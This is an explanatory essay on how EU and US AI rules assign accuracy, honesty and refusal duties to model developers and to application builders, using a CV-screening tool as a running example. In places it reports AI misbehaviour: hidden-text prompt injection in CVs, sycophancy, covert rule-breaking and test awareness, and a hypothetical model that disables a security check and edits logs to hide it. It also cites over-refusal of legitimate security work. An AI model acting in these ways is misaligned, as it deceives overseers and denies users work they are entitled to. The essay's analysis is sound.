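The code is less clear about attacks on ordinary products. Nolte and colleagues infer that the "cyberattacks" in the rules for the most capable models include the attacks listed in Article 15, which would require developers to protect those models against adversarial inputs. The code's security commitment is narrower, covering unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A developer could therefore satisfy the code without training its model to ignore instructions hidden in white text in a CV, unless the same technique could defeat a safeguard against a systemic risk.

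### How consistent the best models are

The missing duty matters because frontier models are not yet reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four closely related versions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter test, a model passed a group of related versions of a question only if it succeeded consistently on all of them across repeated tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this test, with scores from 81% to 92%.

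The test consists of questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it concentrates on known weak spots, and its scores aren't error rates for normal work. Counting mugs is also a different task from summarising a career. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, because it means a single round of testing can make a model look more dependable than it is.

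Most of the failures were lapses by models capable of succeeding. When a model needed to succeed only once in several tries, the five best models passed every group. Across all 18 models, this lenient score was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the strict one.

Lapses are especially harmful in hiring because each applicant usually gets one try. If the CV tool misreads 3% of CVs at random, it will misread about 60 of the 2,000 applications, and a different 60 if the employer runs them again. Some applicants would lose their chance through bad luck. The software firm would struggle to reproduce the error behind a complaint, because the tool would probably read the same CV correctly the next time.

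### What the builder can fix

Random lapses are fairly easy for a builder to reduce without touching the model. The software firm can run each CV three times and use the answer that appears at least twice. If the errors are independent and each run has a 3% chance of one, the chance that at least two runs go wrong is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26%.

That would cut the expected number of misread CVs from 60 to about five, but triple the cost of running the model. It is also a form of the redundancy that Article 15 recommends.

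The calculation fails if the errors aren't independent. A model that always misreads a certain layout will give the same wrong answer three times, and the agreement will make the answer look more trustworthy. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less than it did with text. If the tool sends the model a picture of each CV, extra runs and longer reasoning may not help much.

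The firm can avoid some of these errors by accepting a narrower range of inputs. It could ask applicants to type their work history into a form, which removes the layout problem. This takes applicants more time, and some will give up.

The software firm can also add a fallback, in which the tool checks that every job in its summary appears in the CV and sends any CV that fails to a recruiter unscored. If 5% of 2,000 CVs fail, the recruiter has 100 to read, which takes five hours at three minutes each. That is manageable for one vacancy but not for a company with a thousand vacancies. The employer has to provide the recruiters for this work.

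| Fault | What the software firm can do | What the model developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads two-column CVs | Convert the layout or use a form | Train the model on more layouts |
| Reads the same CV differently each time | Compare several runs and send disagreements to a recruiter | Make the model more consistent |
| Obeys hidden white text | Remove hidden text before the model sees it | Train the model to ignore planted instructions |
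| Learned from poisoned data | Check its own fine-tuning examples | Check the original training data |

The firm can do something about every fault in the table, though very little about poisoned data. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate", which presumably means a firm doesn't have to check data it can't access. From December 2027, the firm can also ask for help under the assistance duties in Article 25.

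Developers may still improve consistency because customers want it. But De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts that a developer has little reason to pay for quality that buyers can't see, and single-try test scores don't show consistency. Public consistency scores would help. Kelly and colleagues have published a leaderboard for their test, and Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If builders began choosing models by their consistency scores, the use-based rule would affect developers through their sales.

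### The missing technical standards

The details of Article 15 are supposed to come from technical standards. These are voluntary, but once the Commission has approved one and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A small software firm would then have something closer to a checklist, instead of having to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

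The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for them, fell behind. They said they would publish a draft without a formal vote if it got a positive result when sent out for comment, and would deal with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gets standards to companies sooner, but the first versions may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

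A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards institute's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) page lists 6 January 2026 as the close of comments and describes the draft's requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning that they apply across industries. The finished standard therefore seems unlikely to set a maximum error rate for a specific task such as reading CVs.

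Cybersecurity is covered by a separate standard, *prEN 18282*. According to iTeh's catalogue, the draft went out for comment in May 2026 and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Even if it is published on time, the European Commission must check whether it accurately reflects the law before companies can rely on it for a presumption of compliance. The high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools less than eleven months after the planned publication date.

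The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management, whose reference the Commission published in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work, so a firm could have excellent procedures for recording test results and still not know which results are good enough.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Providers of AI systems traditionally take part in writing such standards, so some of the companies whose products must be robust will help define robustness. Their knowledge is useful, but outsiders need to see the drafts to judge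 whether the companies are making the standards too easy to meet.

### When the CV tool's model is replaced

Suppose the software firm launches its tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules apply, and the model developer retires the underlying model a year later. The firm must switch to a newer model, which scores higher on almost every public test. Lawyers may disagree about whether the switch is a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. Either way, the tool must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so the firm has to test it again.

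The firm runs both models on the 500 CVs it keeps for testing. The old model misreads 20 and the new one misreads 10, so the error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%. But eight of the new model's errors are on CVs the old model read correctly, and most of those eight come from applicants trained in one country, whose CVs list qualifications in an unusual order. The tool is now less accurate for that group, even though it is more accurate overall. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to measure accuracy for the particular groups a system will be used on, as well as overall, so the firm can't rely on the overall error rate alone.

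A sample of 500 also gives only a rough estimate, since ten errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 3.6%. The model developer handles far more traffic and could measure small changes much more precisely, but it doesn't know which answers about CVs are right.

The law doesn't define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time. By that measure, a tool whose accuracy rises from 96% to 98% is less consistent than one that stays at 96%, which can't be what legislators wanted. A more sensible rule would require that accuracy never fall below the level declared in the instructions for use, for any group the firm has tested. The firm would then update the declared figure after each change of model.

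The choice of replacement can matter a lot. Twelve of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* had lenient scores between 98.5% and 100%, but their strict scores ranged from 19% to 92%. A firm that tried a cheaper model on a few CVs, and reran any failures to see whether the model could handle them, might notice no difference between the best and worst of these models. It would have to run the same CVs repeatedly to see the difference.

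If the firm had fine-tuned the old model on CVs scored by experts, it would have to fine-tune the new one too and test it from scratch. The old test results wouldn't carry over, even if the firm used the same examples, because the starting model would be different. Even training the same model twice gives somewhat different results, because training involves random choices.

The developer faces a different test when it updates its model. Under the code, it can skip some work, including outside evaluation, if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new version must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't add to the risk. This comparison is a sensible way to detect a new danger, but a version that had become worse at reading CVs could easily pass.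 The software firm would have to discover the decline itself, preferably while the old model was still available, so it should negotiate a period in which it can use both.

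## Who makes an AI model honest under each kind of rule?

Neither kind of rule requires an AI model to be honest in general. The EU's use-based rules require application builders to tell customers how accurate a product is and to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Capability-based rules address deception mainly where it could contribute to a catastrophe. Whether a model acknowledges gaps in its knowledge or gives the real reason for its answer depends mostly on how its developer trains it. Developers have commercial reasons both for and against training models to do this.

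### Four meanings of honesty

Laws and research papers often run together four things that different companies control.

| | In the CV-screening tool | What the software firm can add | What depends on the developer's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The summary matches the CV | Automatic checks against the CV | How often the model makes things up |
| Admitting uncertainty | The tool flags a smudged date instead of guessing | A rule that leaves a field blank unless the CV supports it | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
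| Not deceiving users or overseers | The stated reason for a low score is the real one | Spot checks that catch some false reasons | Almost everything else |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | Applicants who chat with the tool know it isn't a person | A label on the screen | Whether the model admits it when someone asks |

A product can do well on one of these and badly on another, as when a chatbot says that it is an AI and then invents a job history.

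A builder can improve accuracy through retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from those documents instead of from its training. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) note in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that chatbots often misinterpret the sources they link to. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

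False reasons are harder to catch. Suppose the tool gives an applicant a low score and lists a lack of spreadsheet experience as the reason. The software firm can add a line about spreadsheets to the CV and run it again several times. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. The firm can then switch models or hide the explanations, but it can't easily train the model to give better ones, because it doesn't know the true reasons.

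### What use-based rules ask for

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to be honest about the system. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. They must declare the system's accuracy and cover known circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks to people's rights and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These requirements apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

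If the software firm's tests show invented qualifications in 1% of summaries, Article 13 requires it to warn the employer. It doesn't have to lower that rate under Article 13, because accuracy falls under Article 15. Article 13 also requires the firm to describe any features that help explain the tool's output, but not to show that the explanations are true. The instructions go to the employer, so the applicant may never see them.

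Article 50 covers disclosure and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Most of its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* divides them between two kinds of company:

- Providers must design a system so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video.
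- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

A newspaper doesn't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law then relies on the editor to catch falsehoods.

The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI probably doesn't cover the basic CV tool. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, exclude decision-support systems whose users see the output but can't interact with the system. If the software firm adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, it has to tell them they are talking to an AI. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and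 neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". An AI agent that negotiates or writes emails must also disclose whom it is acting for.

The firm can meet most of this requirement with a banner, but the European Commission also expects the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused. If the firm has given the chatbot a human name and personality, a badly trained model might stay in character and deny being an AI. The firm can write an instruction against this, but relies on the developer to have trained a model that follows it. Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and the Commission only encourages their developers to help.

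These disclosures don't make an answer more accurate, since a correct summary and an invented one carry the same machine-readable mark. The Commission hopes that people will rely on AI less when they know they are dealing with it, which leaves them to check its answers themselves.

### What capability-based rules ask for

The EU's code for model developers covers dishonesty as a possible cause of very large harms. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists model tendencies that could lead to systemic risk. These include a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources, as well as misalignment with human intent or values. Signatories need to reduce hallucination only as far as it contributes to a systemic risk.

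The code addresses deception more firmly because deception is part of two of the four risks that every signatory must assess: humans losing control of a model and harmful manipulation. The code limits harmful manipulation to strategic influence on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and neither risk covers a chatbot that misleads one job applicant.

Where the code does apply, it calls for work that only the developer can do. One suggested safeguard is filtering out training data that could teach a model to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Developers must also give some outside evaluators access to the model's written reasoning, if it produces any, unless the model is similar to one already found safe. They must report the limits of their safeguards too. Samwald and colleagues give the example of training on bad behaviour that makes later instances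 harder to identify. This is a particular problem for honesty because penalising the lies a developer detects may produce a model that lies less, or one whose lies are harder to detect.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats some deception as a reportable critical safety incident. This includes a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

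Deception is the only kind of incident in the definition that a developer has to report even if no one has been hurt. The other three all involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights.

Suppose a company uses its own model to write software, and the model disables a security check and edits the logs to hide this. If the episode demonstrates enough added risk of catastrophe, the company has to report it to the state. If the model does the same thing in a test designed to elicit this behavior, the company doesn't have to report it as an incident. This exception is reasonable because a developer that had to report every bad test result might run fewer tests. But researchers find much of the evidence of deception in tests, so the state could miss a lot of it. The reporting rule also doesn't cover a model that lies to a customer about a refund.

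The public will learn still less, because the law, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records act. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly summary.

### Is there a general duty to be truthful?

The claim that neither regime requires models to be truthful in general holds up well. Wachter and colleagues looked for such a duty in EU human rights law and several other legal frameworks, and found only limited ones for particular sectors and professions, such as journalism and advertising. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar point about the AI Act, which requires accuracy of high-risk systems but not of a chatbot that answers a health question or summarises a contract. (The paper also counts evaluating CVs among the uncovered tasks. That may be right for a general chatbot, but not for a tool sold to employers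 for this purpose.)

The AI Act bans manipulative systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses. The ban therefore doesn't cover ordinary false answers. EU consumer law also prohibits traders from misleading people about the main characteristics of a product. Like Article 13 and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, that law governs what a company tells people about its product and doesn't directly require the product's own answers to be true.

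Wachter and colleagues want developers to have a new duty to minimise what they call careless speech, meaning confident, plausible output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucination because it can also convince experts.

A truth duty is difficult because someone has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues accept that a complete fix would require a widely accepted body of knowledge to measure models against, and they favour open, democratic processes for aligning models with the truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If the proof is right, a law can't sensibly demand zero errors.

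A duty to express uncertainty would be easier to enforce. A regulator could ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and check whether it is right about 90% of the time when it expresses 90% confidence. The regulator wouldn't have to rule on any contested question.

### Why guessing pays

Developers have had reasons not to train models this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of training.

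In the first stage, the model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

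They propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a required confidence of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

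OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, published an example from its own models in September 2025. On a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

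The example also weakens the argument a little, since OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower score. The mathematics proves that guessing scores higher under ordinary grading, but not that developers have to train for the leaderboard. A developer with many business customers has a reason to care about false statements if those customers measure them. The software firm could measure them by testing models on CVs with missing dates and counting the dates each model invents.

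### Flattery and deception

Human judgment can also teach a model bad habits. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which can make a model sycophantic, so that it tells users what they want to hear.

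In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in trials with users, and the company released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

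The EU's duties for model developers hadn't started to apply, so the pressure to fix the model came from public ridicule. Ridicule works when users can see the flattery, but a model that agrees with people slightly too often might keep them happy for years, and a company that measures user satisfaction would count that as a success. A builder can prevent some of this by design. In the CV tool, for example, the software firm can have the model score an applicant before showing it the recruiter's opinion.

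Deliberate deception is much harder to fix downstream. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on tests of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model did this in 13% of cases, and extra training against it reduced the figure to 0.4%, an improvement no customer could have made. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop.

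### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Courts have begun to decide who pays for a chatbot's false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against the deployer, Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

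The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the result makes sense for this kind of error, because the airline knew its refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it far more easily than any model developer could.

Claims against developers mostly concern defamation, and the victim is often someone outside the conversation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing law can handle these claims, because a person who spreads a falsehood through a carelessly designed machine is in much the same position as one who spreads it by their own mistake. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that models generally don't copy their text from any particular work, which makes it harder for a developer to blame another author.

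Developers have done fairly well so far when sued over false statements by their models. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because OpenAI's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its AI falsely linked him to the January 6 Capitol riot and that the company refused to correct the error. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on his claims.

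If warnings are a good defence, a developer can protect itself by putting a line under the chat box saying that the model makes mistakes, which costs almost nothing compared with training it to make fewer. Liability that begins only after a complaint has a similar weakness, because the developer can block statements about the person who complained and leave the model otherwise unchanged. Wachter and colleagues are more hopeful about a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, which they see as a possible basis for a broader duty.

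### The promises developers make

The strongest commitments to honesty are in documents that companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has treated honesty and transparency as one of five central values since October 2026. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, covers honesty in more detail. Under it, Claude should avoid even white lies, express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A company that builds a product on Claude can give the model another name and personality but can't switch off that last rule.

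These documents cover all four meanings of honesty in ordinary conversations, which neither kind of law does. But they describe what the companies intend, and a model can fall short of that, as GPT-4o did.

No law requires a developer to promise any of this. The EU's code comes closest, because signatories must specify to the AI Office which principles each model should follow and how it should prioritise them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to the European Commission. The AI Office can therefore compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions, but the code leaves the choice of principles to the developer. A company could file a specification that ranks pleasing the user above telling the truth, and the AI Office would have grounds to object only if that created a systemic risk.

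## Who trains an AI model to refuse under each kind of rule?

Model developers do most of the training that makes AI models refuse dangerous requests. Capability-based rules add some legal pressure, but only for the most extreme dangers. Use-based rules mostly leave refusals to the market. The one big exception is the EU's ban, since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Whoever sells a system that could easily make such images must build in safeguards. When a model refuses too much, application builders bear much of the burden.

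### Why the work falls to the developer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists several ways to train a model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of harmful requests paired with good refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to give answers that people rate highly. The developer also has to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

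If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer or the builder. The law therefore has to provide any incentive to prevent this beyond the companies' concern for their reputations.

A law that relied on builders would work poorly, because a person looking for this kind of help needs only one product that gives it. If 10,000 builders use the same model and 99% of them add a perfect filter, 100 products still provide the help. The person could also avoid the builders by renting the model directly. If a good filter costs each builder €20,000, the total is €200 million, and few builders employ a virologist who could test the filter. The developer can train the model once to refuse, which covers every product built on it.

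Use-based rules are also a poor fit for weapons risks because no builder sells a hiring tool or a travel chatbot for making weapons. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the firm that makes the hiring tool will have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter asking it to mark down women likely to have children, but it has little reason to plan for questions about pathogens.

### Refusals in the Code of Practice

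The EU's code for developers of the most capable models gives eight examples of safety mitigations, one of which is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful answers. Refusal training is therefore optional for a developer whose other safeguards are adequate.

The code makes refusals easier to inspect. The developer's report to the AI Office must list the topics on which the model is meant to refuse. The developer must normally also give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Suppose that version answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions about pathogens and the public version answers two. If evaluators can get 30 answers out of the public version by rewording the questions, the safeguards are much weaker than the first test suggested.

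All this applies only to systemic risks, so a signatory doesn't have to train its model to refuse a recruiter's discriminatory request. The American frontier laws don't specify any refusals.

### The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two bans to the AI Act. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendment, said that victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

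A provider may not put a system on the EU market if either of these is true:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This use-based rule is unusual because its second condition makes it depend partly on what the system can do. Unlike the frontier laws, however, it concerns one narrow kind of harm and has no compute threshold.

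A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency can legally make car adverts with an image generator that has poor safeguards, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

The recitals of the European Union's amendment list refusal training among the safeguards a provider could use, along with cleaning the training data, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports of it. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This requirement is much closer to a safety floor than anything in the American state frontier laws, because a provider could document its procedures perfectly and still break the law if its system kept producing these images.

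Suppose a small firm sells a photo-editing app that runs on another company's model. As the system's provider, the firm has to comply. It can screen each request and scan each picture before the customer sees it, but it can't train the model to refuse. If its filters miss too much, it needs a model that refuses more reliably, which gives developers a commercial reason to offer one.

A developer that sells its own image generator has to comply directly. This matters because mainstream products can cause the same harm as specialist "nudifier" sites. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its Grok chatbot after users of the social network X prompted it to undress women in photographs.

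The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching the high-risk rules. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that small and medium-sized companies again face the lower of the two figures, so a firm with €5 million in turnover would risk at most €350,000.

It isn't yet clear how good the safeguards must be. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. In April, before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, proposed exempting systems whose providers either had adequate safeguards or took corrective action. The final text seems stricter because it requires both.

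The EU's ban on AI nudification can't make every company invest in refusals. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but these sites exist to make the banned images, so training their models to refuse would destroy their business. Regulators will have to remove the sites or cut off their customers. The European Commission has started by asking Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of such apps.

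### Companion chatbots and self-harm

Some American states regulate how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

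New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. A small firm that builds a companion on another company's model therefore has to comply. The model's developer has to comply only if it also runs a companion service.

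The operator can add many safeguards without retraining the model, such as a separate program that looks for signs of suicidal thinking, shows the number of a crisis line and stops the chatbot's usual reply. But in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its models' safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, which companion services encourage. An operator can monitor the whole conversation or limit its length, but only the developer can train the model to behave as well late in a long conversation as it does at the start.

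A flat refusal is also a poor response to someone in distress, who may stop talking. The state laws sensibly require a referral as well. Training a model to respond well to someone in distress is harder than training it to refuse questions about weapons, because the model has to keep talking to the person without encouraging self-harm.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

General consumer law can also give a developer reason to change its training. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical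 advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others.

The states claim that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after Florida had sued it in June. The states still have to prove their case, but the potential cost is large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's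 safety. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's frontier law is $1 million.

The lawsuits put pressure on the model's developer because OpenAI both trains the model and sells ChatGPT to the public. If a small firm had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model and advertised it as safe, the states would probably have sued that firm first.

### Who pays for over-refusal

A model that refuses too much can fail people with legitimate needs. Hospital pharmacists need to discuss lethal doses to avoid them, criminal defence lawyers need summaries of violent evidence, and security teams need to understand the attacks they are trying to stop. If the model refuses these requests, the application builder may lose the customer, while the developer loses only a small part of its income. But if the model helps with a real attack, the developer gets much of the blame, so it has reason to err on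 the side of refusing.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refuse cybersecurity requests. It used 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 times, or 12.2%. A model the study describes as safety-focused refused 19.5% of requests, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

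The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of requests that meant the same thing without those terms. The difference persisted even when the request stated that the work was authorised. A builder may therefore still see these refusals after telling the model that its customers are security professionals.

Some of these refusals may look reasonable to a developer, since an attacker could send the same words and claim to have permission. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging what the request would achieve. Its criteria include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, how technically complex the request is and how often legitimate users make it. A builder could help with the last criterion because it knows what its customers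 usually ask.

The capability-based laws don't penalise over-refusal. Under the use-based rules, a CV tool that won't summarise virologists' CVs might fail the Act's accuracy requirement, but the software firm, not the model developer, would have to fix it. The firm might switch to the model that refuses least, and if that model has weaker safeguards, other models' strict refusals will improve safety less than they seem to.

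### Letting customers change the defaults

Model developers can reduce over-refusal by letting application builders adjust how a model behaves. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a builder can restrict the model to its own product's tasks or loosen some defaults for a legitimate purpose. For example, Claude might say more about maximum drug doses if it has good evidence that it is talking to a doctor. But a builder can't unlock help with weapons capable of mass casualties, or stop Claude from directing someone to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec also lets builders change some behaviours within fixed limits.

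This puts each decision with the company that knows more about it. The developer knows which answers would be dangerous no matter who received them, while the pharmacists' software supplier knows whether it has checked its customers' credentials. But the developer usually can't confirm those checks, so a careless builder can weaken the arrangement for everyone. The developer's usage policies can forbid careless checking, but the developer still has to detect it.

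A builder can also add its own refusals. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, which runs on a small fine-tuned model. Its builders didn't trust the model to follow an instruction not to recommend drug doses, so they wrote a program that checks each request before it reaches the model and blocks five kinds, including dosing for children. The program blocks a request only if it contains both a hazard, such as a drug dose, and a sign that the clinician is asking for advice. A note that a patient has already received 500 mg of an antibiotic therefore gets through.

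In a test of 21 requests, the program made no mistakes, blocking nine and passing 12. The sample is small, so the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. The approach still suits a narrow product whose users aren't trying to defeat it, and the check stays the same when the builder changes or retrains the model.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Builders can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of clearly harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

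The problem has persisted in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful training data did. The paper's method, which tries to preserve the parts of the model involved in refusing, kept much more of the safety while the model stayed competitive at mathematics. Both models are small, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest ones.

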